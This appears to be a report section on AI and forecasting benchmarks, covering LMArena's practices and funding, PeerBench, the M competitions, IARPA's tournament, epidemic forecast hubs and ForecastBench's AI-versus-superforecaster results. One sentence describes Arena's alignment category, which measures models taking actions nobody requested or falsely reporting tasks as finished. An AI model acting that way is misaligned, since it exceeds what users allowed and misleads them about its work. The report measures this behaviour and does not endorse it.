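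Singh and colleagues also found that the site had stopped showing, or almost never showed, 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of those 205, 64% were open models. Retiring models this way can make scores less reliable, because the Bradley–Terry method works best when many comparisons link all the models. Two groups of models that are rarely compared with each other are hard to place on one scale.

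### Arena as a company

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's rules as of April 2026, addresses some of these criticisms. Arena now publishes a list of retired models. A developer who gets a score for a model before its release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If a developer tested a model anonymously, the model's score is labelled preliminary until it has received enough new votes after release. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had promised this label only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. New votes are a good way to correct for luck, because a score that was too high by chance will tend to fall.

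The rules still allow developers to test several versions, withdraw them and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private tests, such as three at a time. Arena still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve. It also continues to show new and leading models more often. It adjusts the scores so that this doesn't bias the ranking, but the developers of those models still receive more prompts.

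LMArena has also become a large business. When it announced that it was forming a company, it promised never to favour any developer. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, in a round co-led by the University of California's investment arm, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In September 2025 it began selling detailed analyses of how users respond to models. Constantin (2026) reports that by June 2026 these analyses were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. That October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

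Arena's *FAQ* names AI developers among the customers for these evaluations. Arena needs continuing business from companies whose models it ranks, so its conflict of interest is more serious than that of CASP, which received a single gift from Google DeepMind. There is no evidence that Arena has changed a score for a customer, and outsiders can check some of its work because it has published its ranking code and part of its data. They can't check the private tests in the same way, and a favour to a customer would be easiest to hide there.

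Arena has begun to rank models on more than popularity. *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026) describes a new alignment category, which measures how often models take actions nobody requested, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. Developers have more to lose from a bad result in this category than from a small drop in popularity, so Arena's independence from them matters more.

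### Two shared leaderboards close

Two public services that had made results easy to compare closed in 2025. One of them, Papers with Code, gathered benchmark results from research papers into tables where readers could look up, for example, the best published score on ImageNet. Meta, which had owned the site since 2019, closed it in July with little public explanation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, opened a page of trending papers as a successor, but the page did not at first replace the results tables.

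Hugging Face had retired the Open LLM Leaderboard that March, after about two years. The leaderboard had run thousands of open models on the same tests under the same conditions, so readers did not have to rely on developers' own figures. Its later version used six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard. Hugging Face explained that the tests were becoming obsolete as models changed, and that the ranking could encourage developers to work on the wrong things.

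The reasons were different, but both services depended on one company's willingness to keep running them. Volunteers had contributed much of the content of Papers with Code but had no say in whether it continued.

### PeerBench: a proposal for a proctored test

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose a test that would not depend on one company or on developers' good behaviour. They compare AI evaluation with university entrance exams, where candidates sit unseen questions under supervision. Their proposal, PeerBench, exists as an early prototype. Its questions come from a network of "validators", who prove their identity and put down a deposit that they can lose for misconduct. A round lasts about a month and has four main stages:

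1. Each validator writes a private set of questions and publishes a hash of it, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can work out the questions from the hash, but changing even one word would produce a different code.
2. The validator puts the questions to all registered models, scores the responses and publishes hashes of those too. Only models released before the validators wrote the questions may take part.
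3. A public source of random numbers selects some of the questions. The validator reveals these, and other validators check them against the hashes and put them to the models again.
4. At the end of the round, the validators publish all the questions and responses and never use those questions for scoring again.

The random check in the third stage makes cheating risky. If a validator falsified the responses to 10 of 100 questions and had to reveal 10 at random, the chance of revealing at least one false response would be 67%. Proving that a response was falsified is harder, because a language model may answer the same question differently the second time.

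Validators also grade the quality of one another's question sets, and a model's final score is an average weighted by those grades. If a model scores 90 on a set with a weight of 1 and 50 on a poor set with a weight of 0.25, its final score is 82, rather than the plain average of 70. A bad question set therefore distorts the final score less than a bad task did in GLUE's plain average. But validators gain reputation when their grades are close to the final result, so a validator who gives a set a low grade for a flaw that everyone else missed will lose reputation.

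The design also requires sealed execution, in which every model runs in the same closed environment. The prototype does not meet this requirement, because validators send their questions to an interface that the developer provides. The developer could read the questions during the round or secretly pass them to a stronger model. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that developers could instead submit their models in a protected package to run on the organisers' computers, but companies may be reluctant to hand over their most valuable models even in that form.

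Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They have not yet worked out a scoring system that withstands collusion among validators and fairly combines very different tests. Publishing every question after one use is wasteful because good questions are hard to write. A new model has to wait for the next round, so researchers get feedback more slowly than from an open leaderboard. Wohnig and colleagues therefore want PeerBench to certify results alongside open benchmarks, not in place of them, with the retired questions available for practice.

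Someone would also have to pay for the computing and the secure servers. Wohnig and colleagues propose modest entry fees, public funding for academic teams, and a neutral host such as NIST, MLCommons or a new foundation, but they give no budget.

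## Shared tests in forecasting before language models: the M competitions, the IARPA tournament and epidemic forecast hubs

Forecasters began comparing their methods on shared data decades before Arena or PeerBench. In the M competitions, which date from the early 1980s, entrants forecast numbers such as next month's sales. Most of these competitions use old data and withhold the last part of it from entrants, much as ImageNet withheld its test labels. The IARPA tournament and the epidemic forecast hubs collected blind predictions, as CASP does. In all three, a combination of forecasts usually did better than a typical single forecast.

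### The M competitions and their hostile reception

A time series is a list of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales. An organiser can test forecasting methods by cutting off the end of an old series, asking for forecasts of the missing part and comparing them with what happened.

In 1974 Paul Newbold and Clive Granger tested forecasting methods on 106 time series and found that averaging the forecasts of different methods improved accuracy. Five years later, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tested more methods on 111 series. They found that simple methods were at least as accurate as the complex ones that most statisticians preferred.

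A typical simple method is exponential smoothing:

new forecast = *α* × latest value + (1 − *α*) × previous forecast

With *α* at 0.3, a previous forecast of 100 and an actual value of 120 give a new forecast of 106. The main complex alternative was ARIMA, a family of models in which each value depends on several earlier values and earlier errors. An expert usually chose the form of the model for each series by hand, following the Box–Jenkins procedure.

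Both teams presented their results to the Royal Statistical Society in London, where many statisticians believed that every series follows some true model and that the forecaster's job is to find it. If so, there is no reason to average the right model with wrong ones. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* reports that one discussant in 1974 called combined methods "non-starters". In 1979 another, Chris Chatfield, suggested that Makridakis and Hibon were "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". Decades later, in Foresight's *M4 Competition*, Makridakis recalled his frustration at being told that he and Hibon did not know how to use the sophisticated methods.

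The first M competition answered this criticism by having other experts make the forecasts. It used 1,001 series from economics, industry and demography, each with 9 to 132 observations. Hyndman writes that anyone could enter. But *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) says there were seven participants, all of whom Makridakis knew and invited by telephone or letter.

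The results, published in 1982, largely confirmed those of 1979. Complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and combinations of methods did better on average than the individual methods in them. The ranking of methods also depended on the error measure and on how far ahead they forecast.

Arithmetic partly explains why combined forecasts do well. Suppose the true value is 100 and two methods forecast 90 and 106. Their errors are 10 and 6, but the average forecast, 98, is off by only 2. The error of the average forecast equals the average of the individual errors when all the forecasts are too high or all are too low, and it is smaller otherwise. It can still be larger than the error of the best method.

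In 1983 Newbold argued against using a single competition to settle such a complex issue, according to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition*. Hyndman nevertheless credits the competition with a profound effect on forecasting research. Researchers paid more attention to which models forecast well and less to their mathematical properties, and they began to automate their methods. But Fildes writes in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions* that by 1995 the competitions had had almost no influence on theoretical econometrics or time series research, and that later citations show the same neglect.

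The third competition, M3, used 3,003 series, and its organisers again concluded that simple methods did as well as complex ones. Yet one of the two best entries was a commercial program with an undisclosed algorithm. The other, Theta, looked complicated until Hyndman and a colleague showed in 2003 that it amounted to averaging a straight trend line with a form of exponential smoothing. The one neural network entered did relatively poorly. A follow-up contest was held in 2006 to find better neural networks. It received more than 60 algorithms for forecasting 111 of the M3 series, but none beat the original M3 entries.

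### How M4 and M5 changed the verdict on machine learning

The 2018 M4 competition had 100,000 time series and attracted 248 individuals and teams from 48 countries, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory*. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, a combination of standard statistical methods. The runners-up used a weighted average of seven statistical methods and one machine learning method, and chose the weights with machine learning.

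None of the six entries that used machine learning without statistical methods beat the benchmark, and only one beat a method that repeats the last value after a seasonal adjustment.

Both leading teams also gave accurate 95% ranges, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. The organisers knew of no earlier method that had done this. The ranges from previous methods had been much too narrow.

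M5 ran in 2020 on Kaggle, the site that took over ImageNet's tasks. Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten American stores, with prices and a calendar of holidays and other events. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest in two stages. For three months, teams submitted forecasts for 28 hidden days and saw their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers then released the data for those days and asked for forecasts of the next 28, with no feedback until the end. Kaggle, Google, the University of Nicosia's forecasting centre, Walmart, Uber and a forecasters' association provided the $100,000 in prize money, which covered both this contest and a parallel one on uncertainty.

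The contest drew 5,507 teams, but only 415 of them (7.5%) beat the best of the organisers' 24 benchmark methods, a version of exponential smoothing. Another 257 teams had submitted forecasts that would have beaten it but chose a different final entry, probably because of misleading scores in the first stage.

An undergraduate in South Korea won with an error 22.4% below that benchmark. His method built 220 models and averaged six of them for each series. Each model consisted of many small decision trees, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. M5 was the first M competition in which all the top methods were pure machine learning.

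The change probably came as much from the data as from the methods. A neural network can't learn much from a single series of 132 observations. Both leading M4 teams trained on many series at once, which forecasters call cross-learning, but those series were mostly unrelated. In M5, products in the same stores shared weekends, holidays and promotions, so a model could apply what it learned from one product to the others.

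The scoring rule also influenced who won. M5 added up sales at 12 levels, from single products in single stores to Walmart's total, and gave each level equal weight. The series for total sales therefore counted as much as all 30,490 series at the lowest level together. The 50 best teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40% on total sales but only about 3% on individual products. When the organisers instead ranked these teams by their average position across all the series, the winner came 13th. The winning method would be little help to a shop manager deciding how much of one product to order.

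Fildes had already warned against applying competition results to other data. A standard form of exponential smoothing had an average error of 1.7% on M4's daily business series, but 11.1% on retail data that he had studied. He recommends that companies use the competitions to shortlist methods and then test them on their own data.

Participants in a later competition, M6, submitted investment decisions as well as forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from M6 that predicting well is different from making profitable decisions.

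### Time-series suites in 2025 and 2026

Companies now train large models on billions of data points from many sources, and these models can forecast a new series without further training. To compare such models, *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) combines 23 datasets with 144,000 series, including the M4 data. The team, mostly at the software company Salesforce, cites GLUE as an example of the kind of benchmark its own field lacked. GIFT-Eval tests models on the last tenth of each dataset. It also provides a training collection that does not overlap with the test data.

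A team mostly from Amazon went further with 100 tasks, 46 of which include extra information such as prices or weather. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, score each model against a baseline that repeats the value from the same point in the last season, such as the same month last year:

skill = 1 − geometric mean of (model's error / baseline's error)

A model that halves the baseline's error on one task and equals it on another has a geometric mean of √(0.5 × 1) = 0.71, and so a skill of 29%. Amazon's own Chronos-2 led with 47.3%, while a combination of statistical methods scored 20.7%. Several of Chronos-2's developers also built the benchmark. Their code is public and other companies' models appear on the leaderboard, but the choice of tasks matters here as it did in GLUE. Chronos-2 is one of the few pretrained models that can use the extra information, and doing so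 raised its skill from 40.9% to 47.0% on tasks where that information changes over time. It would have been competitive without the extra information, and a benchmark that left it out would be less realistic.

By September 2026 the leaderboard had 29 methods. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a model built for ordinary tables of data ranked sixth, behind newer specialised models such as TimesFM-3 and two versions of Chronos-2.

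The test data are public, so there is always a risk that a model has been trained on them. Developers who enter a model in fev-bench must report which datasets they trained it on. The organisers then replace its results on tasks that use those datasets with the scores of an older model that was not trained on any of the data. This gives developers a reason not to train on the test data without punishing honesty too heavily, but it still depends on developers reporting honestly.

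Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, argue that progress on GIFT-Eval has slowed and that suites keep reusing the same old datasets. Their own suite has 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. *TSFMAudit* (2026) checked six existing models for leaks from these datasets and cleared 97% of the dataset-model pairs. Because the suite came out after the models, the auditors had assumed from the start that there were no leaks, so the result is mainly evidence that their method raises few false alarms. Shchur and colleagues point out that nothing stops the next generation of models from training on this suite too.

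Live tests avoid the problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the numbers. In *Impermanent*, Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026) do this for activity on 400 popular GitHub projects, such as how many problems users will report next week. In the first results, up to 12 February 2026, four pretrained models took the top four of eleven places. For single-number forecasts, repeating last season's value ranked ahead of every statistical method. These results cover only a few months and one kind of data. Simple or old methods also do well on other data. In *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026) found that an automatic version of ARIMA remains very strong on data from the M competitions.

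### The IARPA tournament and the first superforecasters

The M competitions test methods that predict future values from a list of past ones. Most political events have no such list, so forecasters have to rely on judgment. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year tournament to find better ways of collecting and combining these judgments. Five university-based teams recruited volunteers and answered the same 500 or so questions, such as whether a government would fall or a treaty would take effect by a given date.

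IARPA wanted a probability from each team for every open question every day. It calculated a Brier score for each day, where lower is better, and averaged the scores over the life of the question. If a question is open for ten days and the event then happens, a forecaster who says 60% throughout scores 0.16, and one who says 60% for five days and then 90% scores 0.085. Daily scoring therefore rewards people who notice news early, whereas a single deadline would reward only the accuracy of the final forecast.

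The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won the IARPA tournament. IARPA had asked teams to beat the unweighted average of a control group's forecasts by 20% in the first year and 50% by the fourth. By Tetlock's account, the project beat that average by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

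Part of the margin came from the way the project combined forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records and recent updates, then pushed the average away from 50%. If several people with different evidence each say 70%, their evidence taken together usually justifies a higher figure. One common formula is

adjusted probability = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

where *p* is the average and the exponent *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The project estimated the size of this adjustment from earlier questions. If the forecasters had all read the same newspaper article, the adjustment would make them overconfident.

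After the first year, the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams of about a dozen. If their success had been mostly luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but they stayed well ahead. This is good evidence that some people forecast better than others. It is weaker evidence about why, because the project had given the same people a flattering title and talented teammates. (ForecastBench now uses superforecasters as a baseline for AI.)

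The project also randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Training that took less than an hour improved Brier scores by roughly 6% to 11%, and people in teams did better than people working alone.

Critics have since questioned whether training and teamwork caused these gains. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and when, and many dropped out. If a training course bores the least committed people and they leave, the average accuracy of those who stay will improve even if nobody learned anything. Team members may also have updated their forecasts more often, which daily scoring rewards. These objections affect the advice companies and governments have drawn from the project about how to train forecasters, but not the project's victory, because IARPA scored each team's combined forecasts on the same questions.

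A similar problem affects the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30%. That figure compares the project's best statistical combination of forecasts with prices on the analysts' internal prediction market, which had little trading. A prediction market the project ran for its own volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market. Much of the 30% may therefore reflect the method of combining forecasts rather than the people who made them.

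The tournament ended in 2015. IARPA had designed it as a research programme with a fixed end. The agency later ran other forecasting contests but did not keep this one going as a permanent test.

### Epidemic forecast hubs

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has organised flu forecasting contests, now called FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. In April 2020 a group led by Nicholas Reich at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub with the CDC, using a similar design. Each week, teams uploaded forecasts in a common format for the coming weeks to a public website. The Amherst group checked, scored and combined them, and the CDC published the results. More than 90 research groups took part.

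Teams give quantiles instead of single numbers. A 90% quantile of 130 deaths means the team sees a 90% chance of 130 deaths or fewer. For COVID deaths, each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, which together described the team's uncertainty.

The hubs use the weighted interval score, which averages a penalty over all the quantiles, with a heavier penalty when the outcome falls on the side that the team considered unlikely. For a quantile *q* at level *τ* and an outcome *y*, the penalty is

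2*τ*(*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*, and 2(1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if it is below

Lower scores are better, and if a team gives only a median, its score is the absolute error. In the table, two teams give the same median of 100 deaths but different 10% and 90% quantiles.

| | 10% quantile | 90% quantile | Score if 110 die | Score if 150 die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident team | 80 | 130 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
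| Cautious team | 50 | 200 | 13.3 | 26.7 |

If 150 people die, the confident team's penalties are 14, 50 and 36, which average 33.3. The confident team does better when the outcome is close to its median and worse when it is far away. Like the Brier score, this score is proper. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench use closely related scores.

The hub's combined forecast was the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile. The hub had first used the mean, but one extreme forecast can distort a mean. If three teams predict 100, 110 and 900 deaths, the mean is 370 and the median is 110.

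The hub's organisers and many of the teams evaluated forecasts of COVID deaths from April 2020 to October 2021 and found that the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Of the 27 single models that submitted regularly, only about two-thirds beat a baseline that roughly assumed the latest weekly figure would continue. The single models' accuracy also varied a lot between states and periods. Like a biologist using CASP's results, a health agency can't tell in advance whose forecast will be best, so the combined forecast is a dependable choice.

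The combined flu forecast ranked second in the 2021–22 season and fifth in 2022–23. Six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23.

Combining forecasts did not help much when all the models missed the same thing. Fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the forecasters' 95% ranges during the sharp rises in COVID cases in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed warning. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 but kept publishing forecasts of other measures.

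The CDC has gradually taken over running the hubs. Its influenza division organises FluSight, and in late 2024 its Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics took over the COVID-19 hub. The agency has also funded university groups, including the one at Amherst, which helped develop open software that other countries and research groups can use to run their own hubs.

The CDC pays for much of the work, chooses what to forecast and uses the results. This gives the forecasts a practical purpose that most AI benchmarks lack, and the agency has little reason to favour one team. But the hubs depend on the CDC's budget and on government data. The federal requirement for hospitals to report COVID and flu admissions lapsed from May through October 2024, so the hubs had no complete national count to score admissions forecasts against.

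## ForecastBench: a standing test of AI forecasters against superforecasters

The IARPA tournament ended in 2015, so it can't measure how today's AI systems compare with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute started ForecastBench in 2024 as a test that could keep running. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, in which AI systems answer a new set of questions every two weeks and a public leaderboard ranks them alongside superforecasters. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, is one of ForecastBench's creators.

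In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best AI systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts were two years old. Both organisations say that no other leaderboard compares AI with superforecasters, so their dispute is largely about how ForecastBench works.

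### One round

Every night a program collects questions from nine sources. Four are websites where people bet on events or give probabilities for them: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The institute calls questions from these sites market questions. One was whether the US would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. The market price is the probability that the site's users collectively give.

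The other five sources are databases. ACLED records political violence and protests, FRED and DBnomics hold mostly economic figures, Yahoo Finance has share prices, and Wikipedia supplies facts such as who holds a swimming record. The program turns these data into dataset questions by filling in templates, so nobody has to write or judge the questions by hand. One question was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain 30 days than in an average 30 days of the previous year.

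At first, a round had 1,000 questions, half of which combined two others. For example, if a question combined a recession and a record stock market, a system had to give the probability of both, of neither, and of each without the other. A round required about 11,250 forecasts in total, according to slides from ForecastBench (2025). By its relaunch in October 2025, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a round had 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions.

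The table gives the timetable, from Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 days before the due date | The institute draws the questions and records the market prices |
| Start of the due date | The institute publishes the questions |
| End of the due date | Teams must have uploaded their forecasts |
| 1 day later | The institute publishes all the forecasts |
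| From 14 days later | The institute scores the forecasts as questions resolve |
| 50 days later | A new system joins the leaderboard |

The ten days give the institute time to survey people when a round includes them. AI teams get only one day, which makes it impractical to answer hundreds of questions by hand and submit the answers as a program's.

Forecasters give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question. The dataset forecasts cover dates from one week to ten years ahead, so some from the first round will not resolve until 2034.

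Each market question comes with the market price from the day the institute drew the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. On the Tournament leaderboard, teams may use this price and build any scaffold, a program that searches for information, calls a language model several times and combines its answers. A separate Baseline leaderboard ranks language models that are given no prices or tools.

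The institute makes new systems wait because early rankings are unstable. Systems can join a preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, but it covers only dataset questions.

### Licences, funding and control

Anyone may reuse ForecastBench's code under the MIT licence and its data under CC BY-SA 4.0. Manifold and Metaculus normally forbid others to redistribute their questions, but gave the institute permission. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the scores, as a writer using the name Dominus did in *The Copier Line* (2026). Competitors can disclose less than in CASP, since they need not explain their methods and some enter anonymously.

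A grant from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, pays for the benchmark until at least mid-2027. The institute has promised to keep the data online if it gets no more funding, but it hasn't promised to run new rounds or score the forecasts that are still open.

The institute decides on changes itself and lists them in a public changelog. Teams can raise problems in an online forum. Good Judgment had no part in designing the test, although its superforecasters are the standard for everyone else.

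Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, republishes the scores alongside those of other AI benchmarks.

### Scoring people and programs on different questions

A plain Brier score is unfair when forecasters answer different questions, because some sets are more predictable than others. Since the relaunch the institute has used a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, the market itself is the measure of difficulty:

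adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score on the same questions

Here the market's score uses the price on the due date. Lower is better, and a negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. The institute then adds back the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, about 0.077 in August 2026, so that the result resembles an ordinary Brier score. Finally, it converts this into the Brier Index:

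Brier Index = (1 − √score) × 100

On this scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. In the invented example below, forecaster A has easy questions and forecaster B has hard ones.

| | Brier score | Market's Brier score | Adjusted score | After adding 0.077 | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.04 | +0.01 | 0.087 | 70.5 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.047 | 78.3 |

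A has the better plain score, but B ranks higher for beating the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did on them. It uses a statistical model to estimate each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together. Suppose superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new AI model beats the old one by 0.02 on the 2026 questions. The superforecasters' estimated lead over the new model is then 0.01, even though the two never answered the same question.

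This comparison assumes that the old model forecasts as well in 2026 as it did in 2024. But its knowledge goes out of date, which makes the new model look better than it is. According to Dominus, the institute therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty once its training data is more than a year old. That reduces the bias, but comparing 2024 with 2026 then requires a chain of several models, each of which adds some error.

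The overall score gives equal weight to the set of market questions and the set of dataset questions. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, compared with 521 of their dataset questions by Dominus's count, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each dataset question.

The institute adopted the Brier Index in March 2026 because few people can interpret a squared probability. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, first claimed that the index was proper, meaning that forecasters expect to score best by reporting their true beliefs, then withdrew the claim in an addendum. On a single question, the index measures the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating. Over hundreds of questions, this incentive almost disappears because one answer changes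 the average so little. The index also ranks forecasters in the same order as the adjusted Brier score it comes from.

### From a clear human lead to likely parity

The human forecasts come from surveys for a single round in July 2024. The institute recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook and Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and each spent an hour on 20 questions. It also recruited 39 superforecasters and gave them nine days. Each group covered 200 questions in total, and the institute used the group's median forecast for each one.

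Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the public 0.121, and the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. If superforecasters were only as good as the public or Claude, the chance of a gap this large would be below one in a thousand. Claude had the market prices, and the best model without them scored 0.136. Some market questions were still open, so the institute scored forecasts on those questions against the latest market price instead of the outcome.

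AI models did especially badly on combined questions. When Karger and colleagues included these in the comparison, the gap widened. Superforecasters scored 0.076 and the best AI model scored 0.130. The institute had not asked people the combined questions, so Karger and colleagues multiplied people's probabilities for the two separate events as though the events were unrelated. Superforecasters could probably have done better by taking the links between events into account.

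By October 2025 many models had overtaken the public, but not superforecasters. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). But Bastani and colleagues, who reported these scores, also disclosed that GPT-4.5 was largely copying the market. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Some newer models ranked below it on market questions, probably because they copied less.

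Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026, their estimate was March 2027 using Brier scores and May 2027 using the Brier Index. The same data gave two dates because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028 and the median expert expected it by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

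The institute announced in July 2026 that AI had likely matched superforecasters, well before most of these dates. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. An AI system also ranked above superforecasters on market questions for the first time.

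The institute compared each system with the superforecasters by calculating a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above 0.05, the level below which researchers usually call a difference significant.

These results do not prove that the systems are as good as superforecasters. A slightly worse system could easily produce a p-value of 0.14 when the human sample is this small. The institute cautioned against claiming that AI is ahead, because the results fit parity better than superiority. It also warned that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

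Seventeen entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in July 2026. The institute expected many of them to stay ahead on dataset questions, citing its analysis of how stable early rankings are. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead in March and only one of them still was in April. According to Dominus's summary of the institute's methodology paper, even after the 50-day wait, only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

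Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites the July result for the claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". The result gives some support to "equal" but not to "beat". de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is more careful and explains that parity here means "statistically indistinguishable". He had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works with an AI forecasting company. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, also found no significant difference between the professional forecasters at Metaculus, another forecasting platform, and a team of the ten best AI systems.

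Parity on yes-or-no questions may not extend to other kinds. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute tested conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election, and found AI significantly worse at them. The institute is preparing a new test. It is also using a computer strategy game to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

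### The frozen human baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days after the announcement. Its main objection is that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, quotes the institute as confirming that the newer models and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions (*The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*).

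Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells superforecasters' work to companies and governments, owns the trademark on the word and is building its own AI tools. But the institute accepts the basic point about the old baseline, and Bastani and colleagues had already written in 2025 that the comparison was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

It is harder to say how much it matters that forecasters answered different questions. For market questions, Dominus checked one possible source of unfairness. The average entry does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so a forecaster who happened to get many such questions would have an advantage. Reweighting the questions to correct for this changed the superforecasters' expected score by only 0.0006. No similar check is available for dataset questions, where the comparison depends on the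 chain of models.

Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", although its own research found that teams do better. This is only partly right, because about halfway through the nine days the institute let them see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions and answer extra ones. But they could not keep updating afterwards, and each question had about eight forecasters, while Good Judgment says it uses at least 16 even for a basic job.

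A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made the opposite complaint in 2025, that comparing one AI model with the median of several superforecasters favours the humans. Averaging forecasts does improve accuracy, as the M competitions showed. The objection applies less to the 2026 result, because Cassi's system also combines several models.

AI teams have had another advantage since 2024. The institute publishes its templates, past questions and answers, and expressly allows people to train models on them. The superforecasters saw the templates for the first time in July 2024, whereas an AI team can now practise on dozens of rounds. This is a drawback of making the data open, although learning how often riots increase from one month to the next is a real part of forecasting.

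Good Judgment also objects that many market questions are really dataset questions. Its examples are whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. A program can estimate both from past figures. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new situations with little data, and a high score on ForecastBench is weaker evidence that a program can forecast those well.

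One superforecaster in the institute's survey pointed out that with so many AI entries, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. Private testing caused the same problem on Arena. The institute calculates its p-values as if each leading system were the only entrant, so they do not account for choosing the leader from many entries.

### What copying the market would score

Since every forecaster gets the market price, Dominus calculated what someone would score by submitting it unchanged. On 3,175 resolved questions, the price on the due date had a Brier score of 0.077, and the ten-day-old price had 0.084. In August 2026, a forecaster who submitted the old price would have had a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Always answering 50% scores 50, so copying the price closes most of the gap between that score and the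 top of the leaderboard.

The institute runs its own models both with and without the market price. Their median index is 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would score 70.9, so on average these models made their forecasts less accurate by departing from it.

Dominus then tested all 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions and reports that 442 did significantly worse than "the price they were shown". That wording is inaccurate, because the test uses the institute's adjusted score, which compares forecasts with the price on the due date. The price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate, so some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price they were given.

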